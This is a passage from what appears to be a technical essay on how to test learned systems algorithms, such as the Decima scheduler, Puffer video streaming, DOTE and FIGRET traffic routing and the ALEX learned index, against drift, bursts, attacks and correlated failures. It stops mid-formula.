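The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a company tests a scheduler on one cluster for 30 days, running 10,000 jobs a day, and none of the 300,000 jobs fails. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.001 per cent on the failure rate. But jobs that run on the same day share the same machines, the same users and often the same burst of traffic, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

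A formula from survey sampling gives a rough correction. If the jobs come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between two jobs in the same group, then n jobs carry about as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 10,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the 300,000 jobs are worth about 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 0.1 per cent. If every day is either entirely good or entirely bad, they are worth 30, and the limit is 10 per cent.

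The correction covers only variation between days like those in the test. A month of testing in spring misses the Christmas rush, and a cluster of new machines may not behave like one that mixes old and new. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

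An average is also harder to measure when a few runs take far longer than the rest. Suppose 9,999 runs in 10,000 take one second and the remaining one takes 10,000 seconds. The true average is two seconds. A test of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of missing the slow case, in which case the measured average is one second. If the test includes one slow run, the measured average is about 11 seconds. Getting within 10 per cent of the true average, with 95 per cent confidence, takes nearly a million runs. Fewer than 100 would be enough if the times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half the average.

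### Thirteen years of television

An experiment with streamed video shows how much data a real comparison can need. For *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) ran Puffer, a public website that streams television. Puffer sends video in chunks of about two seconds, and an algorithm decides how heavily to compress each one. Lighter compression gives a better picture but makes the chunk larger, and the video stalls if a chunk arrives too late.

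One of the algorithms, BBA, is a simple rule that chooses the chunk size according to how many seconds of video the viewer's device already has in reserve. Another, Pensieve, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and its designers had reported gains of 12 to 25 per cent. Yan and colleagues assigned each visit at random to one of five algorithms without telling the viewer which. The main trial lasted about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing. Three of the five did as follows:

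| Algorithm | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| BBA, a simple rule | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve, trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| Fugu, a conventional controller with a learned prediction | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

Pensieve's viewers spent about a tenth less time waiting on stalled video than BBA's, but this difference could easily be chance. Even with at least two and a half years of viewing for each algorithm, the margin of error on stalled time was between 13 and 21 per cent either way. Only 4 per cent of the streams stalled, so the comparison depends on about eight days of stalled video. If the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it does for ordinary averages, reducing it from 15 per cent to 5 per cent would take nine times as much data, or more than 22 years of viewing for each algorithm.

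Earlier studies had claimed improvements of 3 to 25 per cent based on recorded network speeds or live tests lasting hours or days. Yan and colleagues calculate that a year of viewing for each algorithm would not be enough to distinguish a 20 per cent reduction in stalls from chance. They also cite a Facebook trial covering 30 million streams, in which an algorithm similar to Pensieve produced no change in stalls beyond statistical noise.

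The comparison was not entirely fair to Pensieve. It optimized for a high data rate, while the other algorithms optimized directly for the picture-quality measure in the table and received more information about each chunk. But Pensieve's training also seems to have been a weakness. When the researchers retrained it on network speeds recorded from Puffer's own viewers, its results were similar, which suggests that replaying recorded speeds in a simulator leaves out something important about real networks.

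Fugu, the researchers' own design, had fewer stalls and better picture quality than BBA. It learns from Puffer's real traffic to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive, and a conventional controller uses those predictions to make the decision. Its success is evidence for putting predictions inside a conventional algorithm, although the trial used a single server at one university.

### How Decima schedules jobs

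Schedulers for computing clusters have had no public trial on that scale. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) presents Decima, the best-known learned scheduler. Decima was built for Spark, a system that spreads large data-processing jobs over many machines. A Spark job consists of stages, and some stages cannot start until others have finished. The scheduler decides which stage to run next and how many worker processes to give each job.

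Adding workers does not always speed up a job. On 100 gigabytes of data, one test query kept getting faster up to 40 parallel tasks, while another gained little beyond 20. A scheduler that gives the whole cluster to the shortest job therefore wastes many workers.

Decima works as follows:

1. When a job arrives or a stage finishes, a neural network summarises every waiting job in a few lists of numbers. It takes account of how the job's stages depend on one another.
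2. A second network uses these summaries to score the stages that are ready to run and the number of workers each job might have. Decima chooses a stage and a number of workers from the scores.
3. Both networks learn by reinforcement learning on many simulated workloads, with higher rewards when jobs spend less time in the system.

An untrained scheduler falls further behind as jobs keep arriving, and it learns little from a backlog it can't clear. Mao and colleagues therefore began with short simulations and gradually lengthened them. Any scheduler looks good when few jobs arrive, so their training method also accounts for the actual sequence of arrivals when evaluating each choice.

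On a cluster of 25 machines, Decima reduced the average completion time by at least 21 per cent compared with hand-tuned heuristics, with up to a twofold improvement when the cluster was busy. Mao and colleagues note that two simple scheduling rules have a bounded competitive ratio in a basic theoretical model but are far from optimal on a real Spark cluster. Decima replaces heuristics, so the case for it depends on whether the 21 per cent reduction would also occur elsewhere.

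### Nine predictions about learned schedulers

*Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-examined Decima and two other influential systems: DeepRM, which allocates processors and memory to waiting jobs, and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which adjusts the number and size of the copies of a service as demand changes. Researchers have worked on such systems for over a decade, but companies do not run them at scale. The usual explanation is that the performance of learned policies degrades more than that of simple rules when conditions are worse than in the laboratory.

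Khilji and colleagues turned this explanation into nine predictions, one for each combination of three systems and three disturbances:

- Late readings: the algorithms see the state of the system as it was some time ago, 10 seconds in the autoscaler's case.
- A heavier tail: very large jobs become more common.
- Altered readings: small changes, chosen to mislead the learned policy, corrupt what it sees, while its comparator sees the true state.

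Before each disturbed test, the researchers fixed the comparator, the size of the disturbance, the measure of success and the statistical test in a dated document. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents researchers from choosing the most favourable analysis after seeing the results. They did 30 paired runs for each prediction, with both algorithms facing the same workload in each pair, so differences in difficulty between workloads largely cancelled out. They also adjusted the statistics because running nine tests gives nine chances of a lucky result.

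Each figure below is the comparator's average cost minus the learned policy's. A positive number means the learned policy did better, and a prediction succeeded only if the number was negative. The three systems use different units, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| System and measure | Late readings | Heavier tail | Altered readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, slowdown | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
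| Rossi's autoscaler, cost | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |
| Decima, completion time | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The two that succeeded provide little evidence about disturbances, because the autoscaler was already performing 85.8 units worse than its comparator under normal conditions.

Khilji and colleagues reject the conclusion that learned policies cope well with difficult conditions. This table alone might suggest it, but the details support their view.

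### From 965 to 23

The autoscaler was compared with a simple threshold rule that came with the simulator. The rule adds copies of the service when the machines are busy and removes copies when the machines are idle. With readings 10 seconds old, it keeps reacting to a problem it has already corrected, so it swings between too many copies and too few. At times the load reached about three times what the running copies could handle.

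Companies use controllers that avoid this. Khilji and colleagues wrote one that follows the specification of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running services on clusters. It ignores deviations of less than 10 per cent from its target, and before it removes any copies it waits to see whether demand has stayed low for 300 seconds. They repeated the autoscaler's tests with this controller as the comparator:

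| Condition | Learned policy's lead over the threshold rule | Learned policy's lead over the Kubernetes-style controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Late readings | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier tail | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Altered readings | −91.0 | −36.8 |

The learned policy's lead with late readings fell from 965 units to 23, and the policy lost in the other three conditions. The researchers also tried eight settings of the new controller. With late readings, the learned policy never led by more than 62 units, and the controller won at several settings.

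The two columns show that the more cautious controller costs about 54 units more than the threshold rule in normal conditions and about 942 units less when readings are late. It is therefore the better choice if readings are late more than about 5 per cent of the time. Both controllers are conventional, so an unfavourable condition can affect the outcome more than whether an algorithm uses learning.

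The result also depends on whether the learned policy keeps learning while it runs, as Rossi's autoscaler normally does. When Khilji and colleagues froze it after training, its cost in normal conditions roughly tripled, and when readings arrived late it performed worse than the threshold rule by 234 units. An engineer who froze the policy so that reviewers could examine a fixed version would deploy a much worse system than the published one.

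DeepRM's large lead when readings arrive late has a similar weakness. Its comparator, relying on outdated readings, often chose actions that were impossible to carry out. The test then made the comparator do nothing, which happened in 69 per cent of steps. Substituting a more sensible action for the impossible ones reduced DeepRM's lead by 63 per cent.

### Decima's 3 per cent

Decima's published gain of 21 per cent is harder to assess. Its designers released a simulator but not the Spark cluster on which they measured the gain, and the release has no working version of Graphene, one of the strongest schedulers they compared Decima with. Khilji and colleagues trained Decima in full with the released code. In normal conditions, it beat the strongest conventional scheduler in the released evaluation, which gives each job a fixed share of the workers, by 3.0 per cent.

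The 3.0 per cent figure means that an outsider cannot confirm the published 21 per cent gain from the released material. It does not refute that gain, because the two figures were measured against different baselines and one comes from a simulator.

Decima did well in some of the disturbed tests. When readings were delayed by the main setting, it won all 30 runs, by 24 to 40 per cent. But at a quarter of that delay, the fixed-share scheduler won 24 of the 30 runs. A study that tested only one length of delay could have confidently reported either result.

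Decima's lead was much less certain with a heavier tail. It did better in only 16 of the 30 runs, and a few large differences produced most of the average gain. Thirty runs are too few to overcome the problem with heavy-tailed costs described earlier.

Khilji and colleagues also compared Decima with a scheduler that favours the job with the least remaining work, which they describe as a stronger comparator. Decima beat it in all four conditions. But in the three disturbed conditions, Decima's leads were far larger than its leads over the fixed-share scheduler. The new comparator therefore seems to have been the weaker one in these tests, so beating it adds little to the case for Decima.

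The re-evaluation covers only three systems, two of which share some of their designers, and its simulators leave out much of what slows real clusters, such as programs competing for the same hardware. The autoscaler's 30 runs were consecutive slices of a single recording, although the researchers checked for dependence between them and found too little to change the results.

The evidence therefore gives a company little reason to replace a working scheduler with one of these three, but it also lends little support to the claim that learned schedulers break down under realistic conditions. With sound comparators, the seven failed predictions would have been strong evidence of robustness.

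### What a convincing test contains

A learned algorithm should be compared with the one the company already runs, using the settings its operators use. Khilji and colleagues recommend including deployed controllers as well as academic ones, and their autoscaler results show why. An earlier index benchmark by Marcus and colleagues showed how much a badly optimised competing algorithm can distort a result.

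The testers should register the disturbances in advance, including several sizes of each, because one size was not enough to settle the question for Decima. Late readings, bursts of traffic and failed machines are obvious candidates. The testers can also search for inputs on which the new algorithm does badly.

Testers should report the worst runs as well as the average. By the rule of three, they need at least about 3,000 independent requests with none late to support a promise that 99.9 per cent of requests will finish within 100 milliseconds. They need more if some are late. A test of 200 requests cannot support the promise, however good its average is.

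Reporting each measure separately is safer than combining them into a single score. The score in the autoscaler's tests gives 90 per cent of the weight to meeting the service's performance target, 9 per cent to resources and 1 per cent to changes in the number or size of copies. In normal conditions the learned policy made about 1,500 such changes per run and the threshold rule made 56, but this difference barely affected the score. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight on changes to 30 per cent, the threshold rule's lead grew from 99 units to 487. None of the weights they tried changed the winner, but an operator whose services are slow to restart would want to know about the 1,500 changes.

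Even a good simulation leaves doubt about real conditions, so the last step is a staged roll-out. Suppose a scheduler handles a million jobs a day. Engineers first give the new algorithm a random 1 per cent of them, so that if it fails badly, the old one is still handling the other 99 per cent. If no job fails in a week, the new algorithm has handled 70,000 jobs, and the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.004 per cent before any correction for dependence. The engineers decide beforehand which results would make them stop. If none of these occurs, they move to 10 per cent of the jobs, then half, and finally all of them.

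Google's live tests of NILAS followed this pattern, and its measurements of AlphaEvolve's rule after deployment served a similar purpose. Each stage should last long enough to include the relevant busy periods, such as the end of the month. Some faults appear only at full scale. For example, a scheduler that sends every job to the fastest machines may perform very well when it handles 1 per cent of the jobs but overload those machines when it handles all of them.

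Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing a bug can introduce a new one, and that only long use without failure can justify confidence in the changed program. The same reasoning applies to a retrained model, so a company that retrains every month never has more than a month of direct evidence about the version it is running. Frequent retraining may not improve a model enough to justify losing that evidence. Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day and could not show that it did better than older versions.

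## What happens when the inputs change

A staged roll-out tests an algorithm only on the inputs that arrive while it runs, and the workload may change a month later. The break-even formula assumes, among other things, that the inputs keep the same distribution, that nobody chooses them maliciously and that failures are independent. Which of these assumptions fails depends on how the inputs change.

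Drift is gradual, as when a company's customers slowly move from one region to another. The failure probability p and the gain g change slowly enough for engineers to measure them again. A sudden change, such as a news event that sends millions of people to one website, makes the old values useless within minutes. It also breaks the assumption of independence, because the model makes all its decisions on the same unfamiliar inputs. An adversary breaks the assumption that nobody chooses inputs to do harm. Past failures and losses then don't reliably predict p and L, because an attacker looks for the most damaging input.

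### Splitting traffic between paths

Large companies connect their data centres with private networks, where traffic can drift, surge or lose a link without warning. Traffic engineering is the task of splitting the flow between each pair of sites over several paths, so that the busiest link is as lightly loaded as possible. A link's utilisation is its traffic divided by its capacity, and the aim is to minimise

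max (traffic on link e / capacity of link e), taken over all links e.

Every few minutes, a controller sets the splits for traffic that has not yet arrived. The usual method is to forecast the demand between each pair of sites and then solve a linear program for that forecast.

Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*, show how a good forecast can lead to bad routing. Sites A and B each send traffic to D, either over their own direct link or through C, and they share the link from C to D. Every link can carry 1 unit. In each interval one site, picked at random, sends 5/3 units and the other sends 5/6. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 5/4 units for each site, and the best split for that forecast sends two thirds of each site's traffic over its direct link. The busier site then overloads its direct link with 2/3 × 5/3,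 or 10/9 units. If both sites send 60 per cent of their traffic directly, no link ever carries more than 1 unit.

Their system, DOTE, therefore skips the forecast and learns the splits directly:

1. Engineers collect months of past traffic as a series of tables, one for each interval, that list the demand between every pair of sites.
2. A neural network reads 12 consecutive tables and outputs a split for every pair.
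3. The training program calculates how busy the busiest link would have been if the network had used these splits in the next interval.
4. It adjusts the neural network to lower that figure, then repeats the process on other stretches of the record.

Perry and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this training, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any rule, comes as close as desired to the lowest possible expected utilisation. The proof assumes that any sequence of 12 tables is as likely in service as it was in training. They call this kind of assumption fundamental to any method that learns from traffic data, but it excludes every change this section covers.

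DOTE was trained on the first three quarters of each traffic record and tested on the rest, using two research networks, Abilene and GEANT, and Microsoft's private network. It nearly matched an ideal method given the future traffic in advance. Its maximum utilisation was up to 25 per cent better than the other methods' at the median and up to 170 per cent better at the 99th percentile. On Microsoft's network it took 0.2 seconds to choose how to split the traffic, compared with one second for a linear program.

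Some routing methods have a worst-case guarantee. Oblivious routing picks one fixed set of splits to minimise the worst case over all possible demands. In these tests it did tolerably on GEANT and badly elsewhere. COPE also keeps a worst-case guarantee while optimising for traffic like that seen before. It did much better than oblivious routing, but on Microsoft's network its advance calculations had not finished after four days. For a network of that size, that left DOTE and forecasting, neither of which has a guarantee.

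### DOTE's own tests of robustness

Perry and colleagues also left DOTE without retraining for four weeks and measured how far it fell short of the ideal rival, in per cent:

| Network and aim | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, lowest maximum utilisation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GEANT, lowest maximum utilisation | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Abilene, most traffic carried | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
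| GEANT, most traffic carried | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The shortfall grew in three of the four rows, and on Abilene it nearly quadrupled when the aim was to carry as much traffic as possible. But it was still small after a month, which is good evidence that DOTE copes with ordinary drift, at least over four weeks. Training for Microsoft's network takes about ten hours, so an operator could easily retrain more than once a month.

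When random links failed on Microsoft's network, DOTE moved traffic from broken paths to the surviving ones in proportion to their existing shares. It did better than a forecasting method that knew in advance which links would fail. Permanent changes to a network's layout are harder for learned routing. *Geminet* (Liu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) reports that existing systems either cannot handle such changes or need too much computation and memory. The paper's own design learns a procedure for adjusting how traffic is split across paths that does not depend on the layout.

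The test with noisy traffic is less convincing because it varied each demand independently. Perry and colleagues multiplied each demand by its own random factor between 0.65 and 1.35. On GEANT, the average shortfall was 3.8 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent without noise, and the 99th-percentile shortfall was 28 per cent. But independent changes largely cancel out on a shared link. With 100 equal flows, they typically change the link's total by only about 2 per cent, whereas in a real surge many flows can rise together. The researchers saw customer traffic on Microsoft's network exceed 100 times its average for long periods.

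### Preparing for a burst

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *FIGRET*, use a small example to show the cost of preparing for surges. Three sites form a triangle, and each link can carry 2 units. Each pair of sites normally exchanges 1 unit, but in a burst one pair exchanges 4. The maximum utilisation under three routing plans is:

| Plan | Normal traffic | Burst between A and B | Burst between B and C |
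|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything directly | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Send half of every flow the long way round | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Split only the flow between B and C | 0.69 | 2.19 | 1.25 |

Direct routing's utilisation is 0.25 lower than the half-and-half plan's in normal conditions and 0.5 higher in a burst. By the break-even formula, its average is lower if bursts occur less than a third of the time. Averages understate the harm, though, because a link with utilisation above 1 cannot carry all its traffic.

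FIGRET trains a neural network much as DOTE does, but adds a penalty that makes it spread a flow over more paths if that flow has varied a lot in the past. On two networks with bursty traffic, it had 41 and 53.9 per cent fewer serious congestion events than DOTE, and its average maximum utilisation was about 5 per cent lower. On networks with stable traffic it did at least as well as DOTE, so a designer can train for bursts without giving up ordinary performance.

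However, the protection depends on past traffic. The last plan in the table works like FIGRET on a network where only the flow between B and C has ever surged. If the flow between A and B surges for the first time, the busiest link reaches 2.19, worse than under either of the other plans.

### Searching for the worst traffic

Instead of waiting for a bad surge, engineers can search for one. For a given set of splits, they look for the traffic D that maximises

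(maximum utilisation with these splits) / (lowest maximum utilisation possible for D).

On the triangle, finding the worst case takes only algebra. If A and B exchange s units and send them all directly, the busiest link has a utilisation of s/2. A has to exchange s + 1 units over two links with a total capacity of 4, so no plan can bring the busiest link's utilisation below (s + 1)/4. The ratio of the two is 2s/(s + 1), which is 1.6 for a burst of 4 units and stays below 2 however large the burst. DOTE's splits depend on 12 tables of recent traffic and several layers of a neural network, so nobody can find its worst case this way.

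*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that automatically searches for inputs on which a learned system performs badly. Some earlier tools needed an exact model of every component. Others treated the system as a sealed box and made small changes to the input to see whether the result got worse, which is inefficient. The new tool uses a grey-box search, which falls between these two approaches and does not need a precise model of every component. It ran faster than earlier tools and found much worse cases. For one state-of-the-art learned routing system, it found traffic on which the system did six times worse than the optimum, a far larger gap than the system's designers had reported. The researchers were not opposed to learned routing, as Michael Schapira also helped design DOTE, a learned routing system.

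The effect of a factor of six depends on how busy the network is. If the best plan would use 15 per cent of the busiest link's capacity, the learned plan uses 90 per cent, and all the traffic still gets through. If the best plan would use 30 per cent, the learned plan sends the link 180 per cent of what it can carry, and almost half of that traffic is delayed or dropped.

The factor of six shows that such traffic can exist, but not that any network is likely to carry it. It helps to estimate L in the break-even formula, but not p. An operator can make the result more useful by restricting the search to plausible traffic, such as demands within the range of past surges. Extreme demand between one pair of sites is not enough reason to dismiss a case, given the surges that Perry and colleagues observed. A case that needs hundreds of unrelated flows to change in a precise pattern is much less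 worrying, unless somebody can control them all.

### DOTE on unfamiliar traffic

In *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) compared DOTE with Symphony, a conventional method they designed for networks divided among several independent controllers so that a fault in one cannot bring down the whole network. Each controller makes its own estimate of demand. On a large cloud network, these estimates differed by more than 10 per cent for a quarter of all pairs of sites.

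These small differences cause trouble because a linear program can produce very different splits from two nearly identical forecasts. One controller may plan to send 100 gigabits a second by a northern route and 50 by a southern one, while its neighbour plans the reverse. A link in the neighbour's part of the network then receives 100 gigabits a second when the neighbour planned for 50. Devraj and colleagues found that such conflicts can load links more than 30 per cent above capacity. The controllers used standard optimisation, so sensitivity to small changes in the input is not limited to neural networks.

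Symphony adds a penalty to the linear program's objective, proportional to the sum of the squared utilisations of all links. For two links, the squares add up to 1 if the utilisations are 1 and 0, but to 0.5 if both are 0.5. The penalty therefore favours spreading the load, and it makes the solution change gradually as the forecast changes.

The researchers trained DOTE on 300 consecutive traffic tables from a large content provider's network. They then tested DOTE and Symphony on 100 randomly chosen later tables and on the later tables that differed most from the training data. The two methods were about equally good at keeping the busiest links from overloading on the random tables, but DOTE did worse on the unfamiliar ones. When the aim was to carry as much traffic as possible, Symphony did better even on the random tables.

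DOTE fell behind on unfamiliar traffic in Symphony's test, as the assumption in DOTE's proof would suggest, but the test probably exaggerates the gap. It used only 300 traffic tables to train DOTE, while DOTE's designers used tens of thousands. If the tables were five minutes apart, 300 of them cover 25 hours, so DOTE would never have seen a full weekend. The result suggests that a model trained on little data may do poorly when traffic changes, but it is weak evidence about a model trained on months of traffic.

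### Attacks on learned indexes

Adding records to a shared database is open to many more people than controlling the traffic between data centres. ALEX, the learned index that accepts new records, reorganises itself and retrains its models as they arrive. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2023) tested ALEX with some records supplied by an attacker. One attack reduced the index's throughput by a factor of up to 1,641. Another increased memory use by up to 31 per cent, and a third exhausted the machine's memory after a few hundred insertions. Yang and colleagues blame design choices that improve average performance but have no worst-case guarantee, the same weakness that attackers exploited in Perl's hash tables.

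*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026), a more recent study, found much less damage. Jue planted harmful keys in four data sets before building the index, and lookups took at most 1.03 times as long, a difference no larger than measurement noise. Adding harmful keys to a running index made lookups up to 2.8 times slower. The effect was weakest on a set of Facebook identifiers, where the added keys affected only a small region of the index. Attackers who knew nothing about the index's internal state often did as much damage by the end as those who could inspect it.

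The figures of 2.8 and 1,641 differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues measured the throughput of the whole workload, including the time ALEX spent retraining. Jue waited for each batch of insertions to finish and then timed only lookups of the original keys. Jue's figure is more relevant to a database that people mostly read, and Yang's to one that users read and write at the same time. Jue also did not test a conventional index under the attack on a running system, so some of the slowdown he measured might come from adding many records.

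A proven bound can limit part of the damage. Jue mentions earlier attacks on the original type of learned index that multiplied its prediction errors by up to 70. The index finishes each lookup with a binary search, so searching a region 70 times as large takes only about six more checks. ALEX has similar protection because it searches outward from the predicted position in doubling steps. These searches limit the time added by a wrong prediction, but not the memory the index uses or the time it spends retraining, which Yang and colleagues targeted.

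The PGM-index, which lost to the recursive model index in an earlier benchmark, fits straight lines to the data and has a proven limit on their error. Harmful keys cannot push the error past that limit, but they can force the index to use more lines, and therefore more memory. This follows from the index's design, not from Jue's measurements, which cover only ALEX. Jue warns against applying them to other indexes without repeating the tests.

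He adds that ordinary growth, or moving data from another system, can look like an attack. Before blaming an attacker for a slowdown, an operator should therefore compare it with the effect of adding the same number of genuine keys.

### Conventional rules also go out of date

A worst-case bound still holds when the workload changes, but many conventional systems have no such bound and depend on settings chosen for an earlier workload. In the tests of DOTE, the best forecasting method worked well on Abilene, where traffic was predictable, and poorly on GEANT. Google protects its data-centre networks against bursts with a preset limit, the same for all flows, on how far each path may be exposed to them. Average maximum utilisation was 9 to 34 per cent lower with FIGRET than with Google's method.

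When a learned policy replaces a heuristic, g should be the difference in their performance on the new inputs. If both get slower by the same amount, the slowdown is no reason to go back to the heuristic. In tests by Khilji and colleagues, late readings hurt some conventional rules more than the learned policies, partly because those rules were weak.

A learned policy can also be easier to update. Retraining DOTE takes a night, while adjusting a hand-written rule may take an engineer weeks. But retraining works only when recent data resemble future data. After a one-day surge, it can prepare the model for a surge that is already over. If an attacker supplied some of the recent data, retraining fits the model to those data too. In ALEX, the retraining itself used up the time.

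### How soon an operator has to notice

The break-even formula can take account of a failure probability that rises after deployment. Let p* stand for the break-even rate, g/(g + L), and suppose drift makes p rise steadily from p₀ by an amount r each week. The benefit per use then reaches zero after

(p* − p₀)/r weeks.

Because the benefit falls linearly, the later losses cancel the earlier gains after twice that time.

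A learned scheduler with the same figures as the earlier sorting example saves 0.7 seconds per job, and a failure adds 100 seconds, so p* is about 0.7 per cent. If p starts at 0.1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, the scheduler stops saving time on average after six weeks, and after twelve weeks the time it has lost cancels out the time it saved earlier.

Suppose that retraining returns p to p₀ but uses K seconds of machine time, and that the scheduler handles N jobs a week. Frequent retraining uses more machine time, while infrequent retraining allows more failures. The cheapest interval between the two is

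√(2K / (N · r · (g + L))) weeks.

With 10,000 jobs a week and two hours of machine time for each retraining, the best retraining interval is just under four weeks, which gives a net saving of about 2,200 seconds a week. Retraining every week would use about 1,700 seconds a week more machine time than the scheduler saves.

A sudden change leaves less time. Suppose the scheduler runs for D days without a failure and then starts to fail on a fraction q of jobs. The earlier saving survives only if the operator notices and switches the scheduler off within

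D · p*/(q − p*) days.

After 30 good days, the limits are:

| Failure rate after the change | If a failure adds 100 seconds | If a failure adds 5,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 16 days | 5 hours |
| 20 per cent | 26 hours | 30 minutes |
| 100 per cent | 5 hours | 6 minutes |

Most of these limits are achievable. Suppose the scheduler handles 10,000 jobs a day, about 0.1 per cent normally fail, and an alarm sounds whenever four or more jobs fail in a batch of 200. A batch takes 29 minutes, and false alarms occur about once a year. If the failure rate jumps to 2 per cent, more than half of the batches set off the alarm, so the operator usually knows within an hour or two. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 12,000 jobs, or just over a day, to detect reliably. That is still soon enough, because drift of this kind takes weeks to use up the saving.

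The six-minute limit is different because an alarm that counts finished jobs will sound too late. A job that runs 5,000 seconds too long is still running after six minutes. The operator needs the guard described earlier, which is a timer on each job and a trusted scheduler that can take over. All these limits also depend on failures being visible. A routing plan that uses twice as much of a link as necessary may cause no complaint until the network gets busy. The operator can check for this after each interval by solving the linear program for the traffic that arrived and comparing the result with DOTE's plan. Solving it takes about a second on Microsoft's network.

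### What an operator can learn before deployment

Testing on later weeks, as Perry and colleagues did, measures how fast performance declined under the drift in one past record, but not the effect of changes absent from that record. Adding random noise tests inputs outside the record, but only ones close to those in it, and independent noise does not produce the surges that do the most harm.

Devraj and colleagues chose test traffic by its distance from the training data, adding up the squared differences between demands. This is an easy way to find unfamiliar inputs, but distance is a poor measure of how badly an input will affect the network. If every demand doubles, the traffic is far from the training data, yet the best splits stay the same. A small increase on one crowded link barely changes the distance but may overload the network. Perry and colleagues make the same objection to judging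 forecasts by their squared error.

Operators can also search directly for inputs that make the learned algorithm perform badly. They can examine any they find, then add them to the training data or write guards against them. If they find none, bad inputs may still exist, because the search does not cover every possibility. Verification tools can prove that a trained network's output stays within set limits for every input in a given range, but somebody has to choose the range and the limits.

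For conventional optimisation there is a mathematical way to bound sensitivity. Devraj and colleagues prove that if Symphony's objective has a suitable shape, any two forecasts d₁ and d₂ lead to traffic plans x₁ and x₂ with

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ C · ‖d₁ − d₂‖,

where the double bars measure the size of a difference and C is a constant. The plan therefore cannot jump when the forecast changes slightly. The theorem does not give a value for C, and a plan that changes gradually can still be a poor one if the forecast is badly wrong.

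The penalty alone can satisfy the condition about shape only if the network has no more paths than links. GEANT has 37 links but about 2,000 paths, with four for each pair of its 23 sites. Designers can add terms to restore the condition, but the researchers considered these unnecessary in practice and left them out of the version they tested. That version performed well, but the penalty alone does not give it the proven bound.

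None of these methods estimates how likely a change is. An operator can estimate the chance of a Christmas rush from earlier years, and can ask whether anyone who can add records would profit from slowing the database down. But there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of an attack that nobody has tried yet.

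## Who bears the loss when the algorithm fails

An operator who knows how often an algorithm will fail still has to ask who bears the loss when it does. The break-even formula assumes that whoever gains also bears the loss, which is nearly true of a slow sort inside a company's own data centre. The company that saves 0.7 seconds on a good run also loses time on a bad one, and if a sort ties up a machine for an hour, an engineer can stop it and run mergesort.

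In a car travelling at 20 metres a second, a braking command that arrives half a second late adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. The manufacturer benefits from a planner that is fast on average, but the loss falls on whoever is standing in those 10 metres, and rerunning the planner cannot undo the injury. A failed public transport plan does less harm to each person, but it strands thousands of people on the same morning, and they had no say in choosing it.

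### The same fault in every copy

Suppose 100 towns each use a route-planning program that fails on one day in 1,000, and each failure strands 1,000 passengers. The towns might use 100 unrelated programs, or they might share one that fails everywhere at once. The average loss is the same:

100 × 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 100 stranded passengers a day.

| | 100 independent programs | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
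| Average stranded per day | 100 | 100 |
| Days without any failure | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| Days with five or more towns affected | about 1 in 14 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Worst day in a typical decade | 2,000 to 3,000 stranded | 100,000 stranded |

The shared program also looks better in a trial. It has a 97 per cent chance of running for 30 days without a failure in any town, compared with 5 per cent for the independent programs.

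Partial dependence matters too. If n programs each fail with probability p, each failure costs L, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total loss is

n · p(1 − p) · L² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With no correlation, the standard deviation is 316 passengers. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 1,040, and complete dependence to about 3,160.

The averages are equal only if the losses add up, and often they do not. Suppose neighbouring towns have enough spare buses to carry 5,000 stranded passengers. Failures of the independent programs would exceed that reserve about once in 900 million days. Every failure of the shared program would exceed it, leaving 95,000 people without a bus. Even with the spare buses, the shared program would strand an average of 95 people a day, while the independent programs would strand practically none.

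Conventional software can also fail everywhere at once, as the binary search bug in Java's library could have. A worst-case guarantee limits the size of a simultaneous loss as long as the guarantee covers the inputs and the code matches the proof. An operator without a guarantee can run a different program in some towns, but this helps only if the two programs fail on different days.

### The lives lost by waiting

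Refusing to deploy an imperfect system can also lead to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, makes this argument about self-driving cars. It compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Over the long term, waiting led to a similar number of deaths or more under all the conditions explored, and in the worst case to more than half a million additional deaths.

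In simplified form, their model calculates each year's road deaths as

M · [(1 − a) · h + a · v],

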